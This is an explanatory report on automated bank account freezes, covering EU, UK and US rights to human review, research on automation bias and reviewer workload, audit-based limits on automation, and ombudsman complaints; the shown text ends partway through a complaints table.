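A summary of the suspicion would be enough in Maya's case. The bank could tell her that it froze the account because of the payments on 3 June, list the personal details it holds about her and ask for proof of what the money was for. She already knows about the payments, and banks routinely ask customers such questions. If the bank used the same format for every customer, the summary would not reveal whether the bank had sent a report. Staff would still need to check each summary, particularly in the EU, where the bank can't disclose that it may be analysing the account for money laundering.

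A summary for the customer won't work if the suspicion rests on a police order or a secret investigation. The bank could instead show the file to an outside reviewer who is legally allowed to see it. The reviewer can notice that the file lacks a reason for the decision or is about a different person with the same name. The Financial Ombudsman Service already asks banks to explain a closure clearly and provide the evidence behind it, even when the bank has told the customer nothing.

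But a reviewer who only reads Maya's file won't learn that the strangers were wedding guests. Someone has to ask her, without revealing what the bank knows. Huang and Grote compare their case worker to a doctor who asks about a patient's habits because the patient doesn't know which ones matter. A case worker who can see the secret file could similarly ask Maya to explain all large payments that month, not just the suspicious ones. This would cost more than sending a letter, and a case worker employed by the bank might be reluctant to find that the bank was wrong.

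Banks could also review at fixed intervals whether they still need to keep the reason secret. Under the British test, the case for secrecy weakens once the authorities have finished investigating, because there may be no investigation left to prejudice. The American and EU bans contain no such test of harm, so a customer there might never learn that a report existed, even after the bank has returned the money.

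## Legal rights to human intervention and to challenge a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have a person review certain decisions made by software. Whether that right covers an account freeze depends mostly on what the bank's staff did after the software raised the alert.

### What Article 22 of the GDPR covers

Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A freeze that stops someone paying rent almost certainly has such an effect, but an automated two-minute block on a card payment, lifted when the customer answers a text message, probably doesn't.

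A company may still make such a decision in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and contains safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

If the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can at least obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must include safeguards, which may differ from these.

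Consent is a poor basis for freezes because any customer, including a fraudster, could withdraw it. The contract exception works best where speed matters, since mules can forward stolen money within minutes, too fast for an employee to review each payment. It is much harder to apply to a laundering pattern that built up over months. The GDPR also has an exception for decisions authorised by law, and its preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may allow. But a general duty to monitor accounts isn't clearly permission to freeze them with no person involved.

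Automation may also be necessary to start a freeze but not to continue it for weeks, because by the next day the money is secure and an employee can read the file. A customer could make this argument, but whether a court would accept it is uncertain.

Using the right can also be slow, because the GDPR gives a company one month to respond to a request and two more if the request is complex. A customer who asks on 4 June for a person to review a freeze could wait until 4 September. The reviewer may then confirm the freeze, since Article 22 guarantees only a review. The GDPR protects only individuals, so a limited company can't use Article 22, and Koffi Agodjro's mosque probably couldn't either.

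Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes over algorithmic decisions to be settled by negotiation rather than in court. A right to be heard by someone who can change the decision is useful in a negotiation, particularly for a customer who has an invoice that was not in the software's data.

### When a score counts as the decision

At banks, software often produces a score and an employee acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

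The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the refusal, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender wouldn't know how the score worked. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if the person never objects.

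A firm that sells fraud scores to banks is in much the same position as SCHUFA. If a bank freezes nearly every account with a high score, the seller's score may count as the decision even though a bank employee carries out the freeze. The SCHUFA ruling was about scores for ability to pay, so a court would have to extend it to fraud scores, but the ruling's reasoning doesn't seem to depend on what the score predicts.

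The ruling is less directly useful when a bank builds its own model, although the customer at least knows whom to ask, because the bank holds both the score and the file. The key issue is whether an employee really made the decision. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and warn companies against inventing human involvement to avoid Article 22.

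| What happened | Does Article 22 probably apply? |
|---|---|
| Software freezes an account above a set score, and nobody looks at it for a week | Yes |
| An employee approves every proposed freeze without opening the files | Yes, because the approval is a formality |
| An employee reads the transactions, can refuse the freeze and sometimes does | No |
| A bank freezes almost every account that an outside firm scores as high-risk | Yes, to the outside firm's score, if courts extend the SCHUFA ruling to fraud |

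These distinctions make it legally important whether a person always had the final say, as Atilio Andrade's original bank claimed. Article 22 applies if that person only clicked through the file, but not if they examined it. The evidence needed to decide this, such as how long the reviewer spent and what they opened, is in the bank's own records.

### What the bank must explain

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22. In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of the agency's automated credit assessment.

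The court held that the agency had to explain, briefly and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

If the bank followed that suggestion, it could tell Maya, the wedding planner in the earlier example, that she would have avoided the freeze by keeping the guests' money for three days. That would give her no grounds for overturning the freeze. But the ruling also requires the bank to explain how it used her data. If her recorded occupation of "student" raised her score, the bank should tell her, and she could then use a separate GDPR right to have the record corrected.

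Under the ruling, a company also can't refuse outright to explain a decision just because the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The same procedure would suit a bank that wants to hide its detection thresholds from criminals. But the case didn't concern secrecy about suspected crime. EU countries can restrict GDPR rights by law to protect investigations, and the ban on tipping off suspects still applies.

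Human review that a bank introduces to protect customers can also reduce what the bank has to tell them. If an employee genuinely reviewed the freeze, the customer can get a copy of their personal data but may have no right to learn how the score worked.

### The new rule for money-laundering controls

The EU has since adopted a rule specifically for automated decisions in money-laundering controls. It is part of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which replaces rules that member states had applied inconsistently with a single set that binds banks directly. The regulation applies from 10 July 2027. Under Article 76(5), which Springlex's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) reproduces, a bank may base decisions on automated processes, including AI, if it meets these conditions:

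- The system uses only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer checks.
- "Meaningful human intervention" ensures that certain decisions are accurate and appropriate. These are decisions to start, refuse or maintain a customer relationship, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, and to increase or decrease the checks on a customer.
- The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious activity report.

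For account closures, Article 76(5) is stronger than Article 22 of the GDPR. Under Article 22's contract and consent exceptions, a person might get involved only after the customer asks. Article 76(5) requires the bank to involve a person in every decision resulting from automated processing to end a customer relationship, even if the customer never complains. The regulation doesn't define "meaningful" intervention or specify when it must happen, but the requirement's stated purpose of ensuring accuracy suggests that someone should examine the case before the closure takes effect.

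It is less clear whether Article 76(5) covers temporary freezes. A freeze doesn't end the relationship, and blocking a regular customer's payment isn't a refusal of an "occasional transaction", which means one outside a continuing relationship. On a literal reading, software could therefore freeze an account without the human intervention that the article requires for a closure.

There are two decent arguments against that reading. First, a freeze that lasts for months could amount to a refusal to maintain the customer relationship, because the relationship then exists in name only. Second, banks often freeze an account while they ask for invoices or proof of income. Such a request can increase the checks on the customer, and increasing the checks does require human intervention, although the freeze itself might still not.

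The condition about explanations is worded more broadly, referring to "the decision reached" by the bank without repeating the list of decisions that need human intervention. A customer whose account is frozen could therefore have a right to an explanation and to challenge the decision, but no right to have a person involved beforehand. That would be odd, because someone at the bank would still have to consider the challenge. Article 22 would also still apply to the freeze if no person had made the decision.

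How much a customer can challenge depends on how broadly the exception for suspicious activity reports is read. On a narrow reading, the customer cannot challenge the report but can still challenge the closure or freeze that accompanied it. A broad reading also covers anything else the bank did because of the same suspicion, so a bank could avoid most challenges by filing a report, which requires only suspicion. The narrow reading fits the wording better, since the exception mentions the report and not the decisions around it. Even under that reading, banks could leave the report out of their explanations.

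The limit on data may also affect which models banks can use. A European bank copying OCBC's model, which uses device data as well as transactions, would have to show that it had obtained each kind of data through its customer checks. That is easy to show for transactions but less clear for details of a customer's phone.

Article 76(5) may help organisations because it gives the right to an explanation and a challenge to "the customer", which could include a company or a mosque. However, the article as a whole concerns personal data, so a bank could argue that only individuals benefit. The rule may not cover freezes that protect a customer from a thief who has taken over the account, because the regulation deals with money laundering and terrorist financing.

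### Why the AI Act gives little help

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. It does not include banks' monitoring for money laundering.

If a bank uses AI to refuse one customer a €500 loan and to freeze another customer's €2,000 of wages, the EU AI Act treats only the loan system as high-risk. The maker of that system must manage data quality, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The refused borrower can also ask the bank to explain the AI's role in the decision. The Act gives the customer with the frozen wages none of these protections, even though losing access to one's own money may do more harm than being refused a loan.

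Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, reported an agreement to postpone the duties for the part of the list that covers credit-scoring systems to 2 December 2027.

Supporters of the exception can point out that fraud detection protects customers, has to work quickly and depends partly on secrecy. Those are reasons to limit explanations and allow automatic blocks, but weaker reasons to exempt the makers of these systems from checking their data or keeping records, which criminals would never see. Human oversight under the Act also doesn't require a person to approve each payment.

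The AI Act's exception for fraud detection doesn't extend to the GDPR, which still covers fraud scores. A bank probably can't avoid the AI Act's credit-scoring duties by calling a system a fraud detector if it also uses the output to decide who gets a loan.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, described this as a move away from the general ban on fully automated decisions. The new text would have set out when companies may make such decisions, rather than starting from a person's right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would have remained, so the new wording would have mattered mainly in doubtful cases.

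Under the proposal, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make little difference to a payment that a bank must block within a second, because no human could decide that quickly. It could matter a lot for money-laundering alerts, which staff can examine over several weeks, because having staff available to decide would no longer be enough to show that automation was unnecessary.

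The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, resisted. Its presidency circulated the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) on 20 February. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure. In April, the presidency confirmed in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) that its next draft kept a prohibition with limited exceptions. That draft moved the point about contracts to a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide courts but isn't binding in the same way as an article.

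The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again started from a person's right not to be subject to such decisions, and kept the rights to human intervention, to give one's view and to contest the decision. Barczentewicz noted that the draft preserved the approach in the SCHUFA ruling, but regretted that what he considered the Commission's most useful clarification remained only in the recital. In June, a joint statement by business groups, published by the Czech industry confederation SP ČR (2026), included Article 22 among its criticisms of the Council's text.

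Member states' ambassadors were due to approve a text before Ireland took over the presidency in July, but the item was off the agenda by the time they met, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations*. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that they agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by late October. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Until the two institutions agree, the existing Article 22 applies. If the final law follows the Council's May draft, customers whose accounts are frozen will keep their present rights, though banks will find it somewhat easier to rely on the contract exception.

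### Britain's replacement for Article 22

Britain has relaxed its rules on automated decisions further than the Council wants to. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Companies may now generally make significant decisions by software alone, as long as they give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about religion or health.

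If a British bank's software freezes a current account, the customer can therefore no longer argue that the bank should not have used software alone, but can still challenge what the bank did next. This limit may suit fraud cases, where an instant block can be sensible and the harm comes from a freeze that nobody reviews, but it suits closures less well because a bank with months to decide could have a person review the case first.

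The new law treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". In judging this, companies must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. An employee's mere acceptance of a fraud score would therefore be weak evidence of meaningful involvement. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could widen or narrow the safeguards without a new Act.

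The Act created a legal basis for using personal data for listed purposes, including crime prevention, without weighing those purposes against the person's interests each time. A company that relies on this basis can't make a significant decision by software alone. A bank that wants fully automatic freezes has to use another basis, such as ordinary legitimate interests, which requires it to weigh the effect on the customer.

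### The United States

American law gives customers no general right to human review of an automated decision. They rely instead on narrower laws, and which one applies depends on what went wrong.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires a bank to investigate when a customer reports an unauthorised payment. This duty allowed Bank of America's customers to sue over a filter that denied their claims. The Act does much less for customers whose bank freezes an account over their own legitimate transactions, because there may be no disputed payment to report and the duty to investigate may never arise.

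The federal ban on unfair and abusive practices covers freezes more directly, as the Wells Fargo case showed. But customers can't sue under that law, so they depend on the CFPB or a state to bring a case, and the resulting orders bind only the institutions named in them. The Bank of America order came closest to Article 22 because it barred the bank from relying "solely" on a fraud filter, but it covered only the bank's unemployment cards.

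A third law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a bank refuses or closes an account because of a report from an outside agency that tracks people's banking history. The bank must tell the customer which agency supplied the report, and the customer can dispute errors with the agency. As in the SCHUFA case, the Act covers the company that supplied the information as well as the one that acted on it. It gives the customer no comparable rights when the bank relies only on its own software and records.

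State privacy laws leave a similar gap. California has adopted rules on automated decisions, but its privacy act exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law, which includes most of what a bank holds about its customers. Federal law also protects banks from liability to customers for filing suspicious activity reports. An American whose bank freezes an account because of its own fraud score may therefore have to rely on the contract the bank wrote for the account.

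## Human review when there are too many decisions

A right to human review helps a customer only if the reviewer is able and willing to disagree with the software. That is hard to arrange at a bank that flags 100,000 customers a month, because careful reviews take time and look much the same as careless ones in the bank's records.

### What makes a review real

To correct a wrongful freeze, a reviewer needs evidence the software lacked, time to consider it, and authority to release the account without fearing the consequences. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, sets out similar conditions in *TechDispatch #2/2025* and describes organisations that failed to meet them.

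New evidence matters because a reviewer who rereads the transactions behind an alert will often find them suspicious for the same reason the software did. In its guidance, the Dutch data protection authority tells reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. For a frozen account, that could mean phoning the customer or asking for an invoice.

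Giving staff the authority to override automated decisions does not ensure that they review them properly. From 2014 to 2019, software at Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the software, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff passed many notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

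Bank investigators also have a reason to fear releasing an account. The insider Mariola Marzouk told AlgorithmWatch that they may have to answer for it later. Suppose an investigator clears 1,000 customers in a year, and 5 turn out to be money launderers. The investigator's name is on those five files. If the investigator had closed all 1,000 accounts instead, 995 innocent customers would have lost their accounts, but probably nobody would have recorded a mistake. A bank could reduce this pressure by checking closures as strictly as clearances, and by protecting investigators who recorded good reasons for clearing someone.

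How often reviewers agree with the software is weak evidence of how well they review its decisions. Auditors found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Officers could have been approving its output by habit, but careful officers would also agree with an accurate system most of the time. A better measure is how often reviewers disagree with the software when it is wrong.

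### Whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested for it in 2,784 people who checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, some of which contained planted errors. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference.

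The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the task's rules. A wrongful freeze is usually closer to the second kind, because the transactions are real but the bank has misinterpreted them. The result about extra work is also relevant, because a bank discourages releases if an investigator has to write a page to release an account but only click a button to keep it frozen.

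In an experiment closer to real banking work, about 1,400 bank and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's policy research unit, reported that they were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the other one. The European Data Protection Supervisor adds that staff tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

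People can also disagree with software too much. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written statements were lies, with help from a simulated AI lie detector. An accurate version of the detector ranked a random lie as more suspicious than a random true statement about 90% of the time, but this fell to 76% when people made the final judgement. Their judgements differed most from the AI's when it was most confident that someone was lying. People's input did not significantly improve a poor version of the detector either.

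The researchers suggest that people usually assume others are honest and are reluctant to accuse them because of the social consequences. Innocent bank customers would benefit if investigators felt the same reluctance, but the study's participants risked nothing by being lenient.

A stricter system can also leave its reviewers with mistakes that are harder to find. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces, most of which commercial face-recognition software could wrongly accept as the same person. Reviewers caught some of these false matches, but fewer of those that would pass the software's strictest settings. They did not know what the software had decided, so they missed these matches because the pairs were difficult, not because they deferred to the software. The same could happen at a bank that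 raises its alert threshold, because it would flag fewer innocent customers, but those it still flagged would be the ones who looked most like criminals.

Much of this evidence comes from people doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four of the latter tested experts on tasks from their own field, and in the other nine, the effect was much weaker among such experts. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, staff who had an algorithm's help were more efficient and more equitable in choosing which families to investigate than staff without it. The researchers also estimated that letting the algorithm decide alone would have widened the disparities between groups.

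The way software presents its evidence can help too. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles that the creditor can win because the defendant never responds. Court lawyers spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen requirements against about 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases that creditors had won and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment.

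In one experiment, 66 law students had up to ten minutes per case, and half had an AI assistant that quoted the passages behind each recommendation. The assisted students judged about five percentage points more of the requirements correctly than the unaided students and took a quarter less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some on points that unaided students got right. A bank could copy this design by linking each reason for an alert to the transaction or record behind it. Replacing the investigator with another AI seems less promising, because in *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) an AI reviewer mostly copied the risk score.

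On balance, experienced staff can correct software, but a bank can't assume that its own staff do. It could test them with a method from airport security, where software inserts fake threats into X-ray images to check whether screeners notice. The bank could mix old cases in which the customer proved their innocence into investigators' work, with the proof available to anyone who looks for it. It could also have investigators record their own judgement before they see the score, as the EDPS suggests for decisions that aren't urgent.

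### How many reviewers a bank would need

In the earlier base-rate example, a bank flagged 108,900 accounts in a month, of which 99,900 were legitimate. Suppose each review takes 20 minutes and each reviewer has 120 productive hours a month, or six hours on each of 20 working days. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) uses the same hypothetical figures of 20 minutes and six hours. Reviewing every flag would take 36,300 hours, which would require about 300 reviewers.

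The bank could instead review only appeals. If 30% of the wrongly flagged customers appeal and each appeal takes 30 minutes, the bank needs about 15,000 hours, or 125 reviewers. If fraudsters also appealed at the same rate, it would need another 11. This approach requires fewer reviewers, but nobody examines the cases of the roughly 70,000 innocent customers who don't appeal.

| Arrangement | Reviewers needed | Innocent customers whose cases nobody reviews |
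|---|---|---|
| Review every flag for 20 minutes | about 300 | 0 |
| Review every flag for 4 minutes | about 60 | 0 |
| Review only appeals from innocent customers, for 30 minutes | about 125 | about 70,000 |
| Cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, then review every flag for 20 minutes | about 53 | 0 |

The Los Angeles lawyers get four minutes per case, which formally meets the same standard as 20 minutes because a person still reviews every case. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites conflicting findings on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. But however much reviewers trust the software, four minutes is too short to phone a customer and wait for an invoice.

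Even 20 minutes may be too little. Zhang and colleagues report that three full-time analysts at OCBC handled 302 mule-account alerts in a month. Assuming 120 hours each, as before, that allows up to 70 minutes per alert. At that ratio, the bank in the example would need more than 1,000 reviewers. Better detection may do more for innocent customers than extra staff. In the last row of the table, it cuts the workload by more than four-fifths, and about 90,000 fewer innocent customers are flagged.

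The number of staff is also a poor measure of how closely they review each alert. Jacques Sudre estimated to AlgorithmWatch that 17,000 to 20,000 people assess compliance alerts in Paris. If they all worked 120 productive hours a month, they could spend 20 minutes on each of 6 to 7 million alerts a month. An outsider who doesn't know how many alerts they receive can't tell whether they have plenty of time or far too little.

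### When to review

A bank can have a person look at a case before it acts, soon after it acts, when the customer appeals, or as part of a random audit.

| Timing | What it does for innocent customers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bank acts | It can prevent a wrongful freeze | Stolen money may leave while the case waits |
| Soon after | It can end a wrongful freeze within hours or days | It needs about as many staff, some of them at night and weekends |
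| On appeal | It helps customers who know about the freeze and can reach the bank | It misses everyone who gives up |
| Random audit | It measures how often the bank is wrong | It directly helps only the few customers in the sample |

Human review before action suits money-laundering cases, where a day's delay rarely matters, and account closures, for which EU law will require human intervention from July 2027. For a suspected mule account that received money a minute ago, a short automatic hold with a review the same day is more realistic. Review on appeal is a poor substitute for these earlier reviews, but it is a useful addition because the customer may bring evidence that the first reviewer didn't have.

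The EDPS warns that random audits find mistakes only after the harm has begun and leave out everyone who isn't sampled. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the software is unsure. A bank that does this must weight the results when it calculates an error rate. If it audits half of its riskiest cases and 1% of the rest, each audited case from the rest must count 50 times as much as one from the riskiest group.

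The bank also has to sample the right decisions. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested language models that decide whether a customer is the person named on a sanctions list. The models compared dates of birth correctly in 98% to 99% of alerts, which the paper considers too inaccurate for a step that decides whether a listed person passes. It recommends taking the human review sample from the alerts the models clear, because a wrong clearance could let a listed person through. To find wrongly frozen accounts, a bank needs to sample the freezes instead, including those nobody has challenged.

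### Why blocked cases do not reveal the error rate

A bank can't always learn its error rate by waiting to see which suspects turn out to be criminals, because a freeze can prevent the evidence from appearing. If a bank freezes an account because it expects the owner to pass on stolen money, the owner can't pass it on, and nobody finds out whether they would have. The same applies to a blocked payment, since there is no loss for a victim to report.

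Banks usually learn of card fraud days or weeks after a payment goes through, when customers notice charges they didn't make. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes delays of weeks to months when cases must be investigated, and notes that investigators reach only some of them. A case without confirmed fraud may still be fraudulent, because the auditor may never have looked at it or may have missed something. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) therefore treats such cases as unknown rather than legitimate.

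Suppose a bank freezes 1,000 accounts. Investigators confirm that 300 belong to criminals, 100 customers prove their innocence, and nobody establishes the truth about the other 600. If the bank counts only the settled cases, it will report a precision of 75%. The true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

A random sample narrows this range. If the bank fully investigates 100 of the 600 unsettled cases and finds that 40 are criminal, it can estimate that about 240 of the 600 are. The estimated precision would then be about 54%, give or take six percentage points. The bank must choose the cases at random, because those that are easiest to settle may differ from the rest.

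Until a bank learns the true outcomes, it can watch for changes in its customers' transactions or scores as a warning sign. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this on about 590,000 online transactions with simulated delays of 30 to 180 days. The monitoring always detected a change in the kind of transactions coming in. It missed the change when the overall mix looked the same but different transactions were fraudulent. Fraudsters who imitate ordinary customers cause this kind of change.

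### Letting software act only while audits support it

Deng lets the software take an action by itself only while recent random audits show that its error rate for that action is below a limit the bank has set. Software that approves low scores and blocks high ones can therefore lose permission to do either.

The bank first fixes the scoring model and a list of possible score thresholds. It also chooses a limit on mistakes, a level of confidence and the share of cases to audit at random. Finally, it decides how fast it thinks the error rate could rise. For each possible threshold, the test is:

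U + L × A ≤ α

Here α is the limit, and U is a cautious upper estimate of the error rate, based on audits with known outcomes. L is the most the bank thinks the error rate could rise in a day, and A is the average age of the audit results in days. If the left side exceeds α for every threshold, the software may no longer take that action, and analysts decide those cases.

In one period of the online-purchase data, the bank had finished auditing 6,643 payments that scored below a certain threshold, and 85 of them (1.28%) were fraudulent. The cautious estimate U was 1.906%, just below the 2% limit, so the software could approve such payments. This calculation assumed that the error rate had not risen since the audits, which were about 15 days old on average. If the bank had allowed for a rise of 0.01 percentage points a day, the total would have been about 2.06%, and the software could not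 have used that threshold.

The allowance for change is a judgement, and Deng proves that some such assumption is unavoidable. Old outcomes and current scores cannot rule out that every payment the software approves today is legitimate, or that every one is fraudulent. In simulations where the error rate had risen above the limit, a bank that allowed for no change still authorised the unsafe action up to 99.96% of the time, compared with at most about 4% with the correct allowance.

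With no allowance for change, software could handle 84% of the online purchases in Deng's data, 67% of the card payments and 81% of the bitcoin transfers. The savings in staff time were smaller because analysts also had to audit some of the automated decisions. In total, they still reviewed 24% of the purchases, 46% of the card payments and 43% of the bitcoin transfers.

Auditing more cases sometimes reduced analysts' total workload. For online purchases, auditing 5% of cases left analysts with 27% of all cases to review, because there was too little evidence to automate more. Auditing 10% reduced their share to 23%, but auditing 30% raised it to 38%. Late audit results also limited automation. In the bitcoin data, software could handle 75% of cases when results arrived immediately, but only 42% when they arrived seven periods late.

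The test for blocks is demanding, and only the bitcoin data ever met Deng's limit of 5% legitimate payments. The same limit for account freezes would rule out both versions of the base-rate example, in which 92% and 53% of the flagged customers were innocent. OCBC's model would probably fail too, since analysts rejected 11% of its alerts. A bank could set a looser limit for a short hold than for a freeze, because a mistaken hold does less harm.

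No bank has shown that the framework works in practice. Deng simulated the audits and delays, without real analysts. The limit applies to the expected error rate, so the actual rate can exceed the limit in some periods, as it did in about a fifth of the bitcoin tests. The framework also treats all mistakes equally, so wrongly freezing someone's wages counts the same as wrongly freezing an account with €10 in it.

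A more basic problem is that the test assumes the auditors' decisions are correct. If auditors approve the software's decisions by habit, they will find few errors, and the bank will conclude that it can safely automate more. Auditors therefore need the same time, evidence and independence as any other reviewer.

### What a low reversal rate means

Appeals are the cheapest evidence a bank has about its mistakes, because customers do part of the work. A successful appeal also shows what kind of mistake the bank made, such as an outdated occupation in its records. But the number of reversals depends on more than the number of mistakes. As a share of all freezes, reversals of wrongful freezes equal:

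e × a × c

Here e is the share of freezes that are wrong, a is the share of wrongly frozen customers who appeal, and c is the share of those appeals in which the reviewer corrects the mistake. Suppose the bank in the base-rate example freezes every account it flags, so 92% of its freezes are wrong. If 30% of the innocent customers appeal and reviewers correct three-quarters of those mistakes, the bank reverses about 21% of its freezes. If the phone line is so bad that only 1% manage to appeal, it reverses about 0.7%. The lower reversal rate makes the bank appear to make almost no mistakes, although it has frozen just as many innocent customers.

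Measuring reversals as a share of appeals avoids the problem that few people appeal, but the result then depends on who appeals. Customers with good documents may be more likely to do so, which would make the bank's decisions look less accurate than they are. The bank would look better than it is if reviewers upheld every automated decision out of habit.

The Los Angeles court's debt cases show that a low rejection rate does not mean creditors' claims are sound. Only 6% of defendants in these cases respond. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court rejected none on the requirements that Worledge and colleagues checked, but they found 6 that it should have rejected.

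A high reversal rate is also ambiguous, because it may come from careless freezes or from an appeals team that does its job well. If a bank punishes managers for reversals, it will get fewer of them, perhaps because its freezes improve or because its reviewers reject more appeals. To find out which, it could audit a random sample of freezes that customers never appealed and count how many callers hang up before anyone answers. Bank of America's customers struggled to get through by phone, so few complaints from them would not have been evidence that its filter worked.

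## Appeals to ombudsmen and courts

A customer whose bank refuses to undo a freeze or closure can take the dispute outside the bank. The usual route in Britain is the Financial Ombudsman Service, which Parliament set up as a quicker, less formal alternative to the courts. It is free for consumers, and firms pay case fees.

### How an ombudsman complaint runs

Complaints go first to the bank, which has eight weeks to answer one about a closure and 15 days to answer one about a freeze, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Frozen accounts and blocked payments*. If the customer is unhappy with the answer, or the deadline passes without one, an investigator gathers evidence from both sides and gives a view. Either side can then ask an ombudsman to decide the case. The decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it by a set date. A customer who rejects it can still sue.

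In a freeze case, the bank may have to give the ombudsman service its reasons, the evidence for them, its internal policies and recordings of its calls with the customer. The investigator also considers whether the restriction was proportionate and likely to cause financial harm. But according to its guidance for banks, the service will usually consider a freeze reasonable if the bank imposed it to check for fraud or other crime. Customers often have a better chance of successfully challenging how long a freeze lasted, or how the bank behaved during it, than the decision to impose it.

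An ombudsman can also rely on evidence that the customer never sees. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5896056* concerns a Santander customer, Mr O, who received several thousand pounds in December 2022 and spent it at once. The sending bank reported the payments as fraudulent. Mr O told Santander the money was for Christmas presents, but later said someone online had offered him a way to make quick money. The ombudsman read the fraud report and refused to share it, under a rule that lets her protect evidence supplied in confidence. She concluded that the story about presents was untrue.

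Mr O's changing story gave her good reason to disbelieve him anyway. The rule is more worrying when a customer is telling the truth and his file contains a mistake, because he can't correct a report he hasn't read.

If the customer wins, the service can tell the bank to repay losses such as late fees, compensate the customer for distress and, where appropriate, reopen the account. Lipson's *Locked out*, an investigation for the consumer group Which?, reports that reopening is very rare. Customers typically get an apology and some money, and the account stays closed.

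The Financial Ombudsman Service resolved 46% of complaints within three months and 77% within six in 2025/26, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026). These figures cover all kinds of complaint except those about motor finance commission, and they exclude the time the bank takes to answer. Staff use AI tools for everyday work, but the service says it does not use AI to decide cases.

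### What the complaint figures measure

Complaints about closures and restrictions rose by 44% in 2023/24. The figures below come from Which?'s *What is de-banking and could it happen to you?* and, for the last year, its *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account*. The final column compares them with the number of customers firms dropped each year over financial crime.

| Year | New complaints | Uphold rate | Complaints per 1,000 financial-crime exits |
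|---|---|---|---|
| 2020/21 | 2,281 | 24% | 6.7 |
| 2021/22 | 2,525 | 27% | 7.4 |
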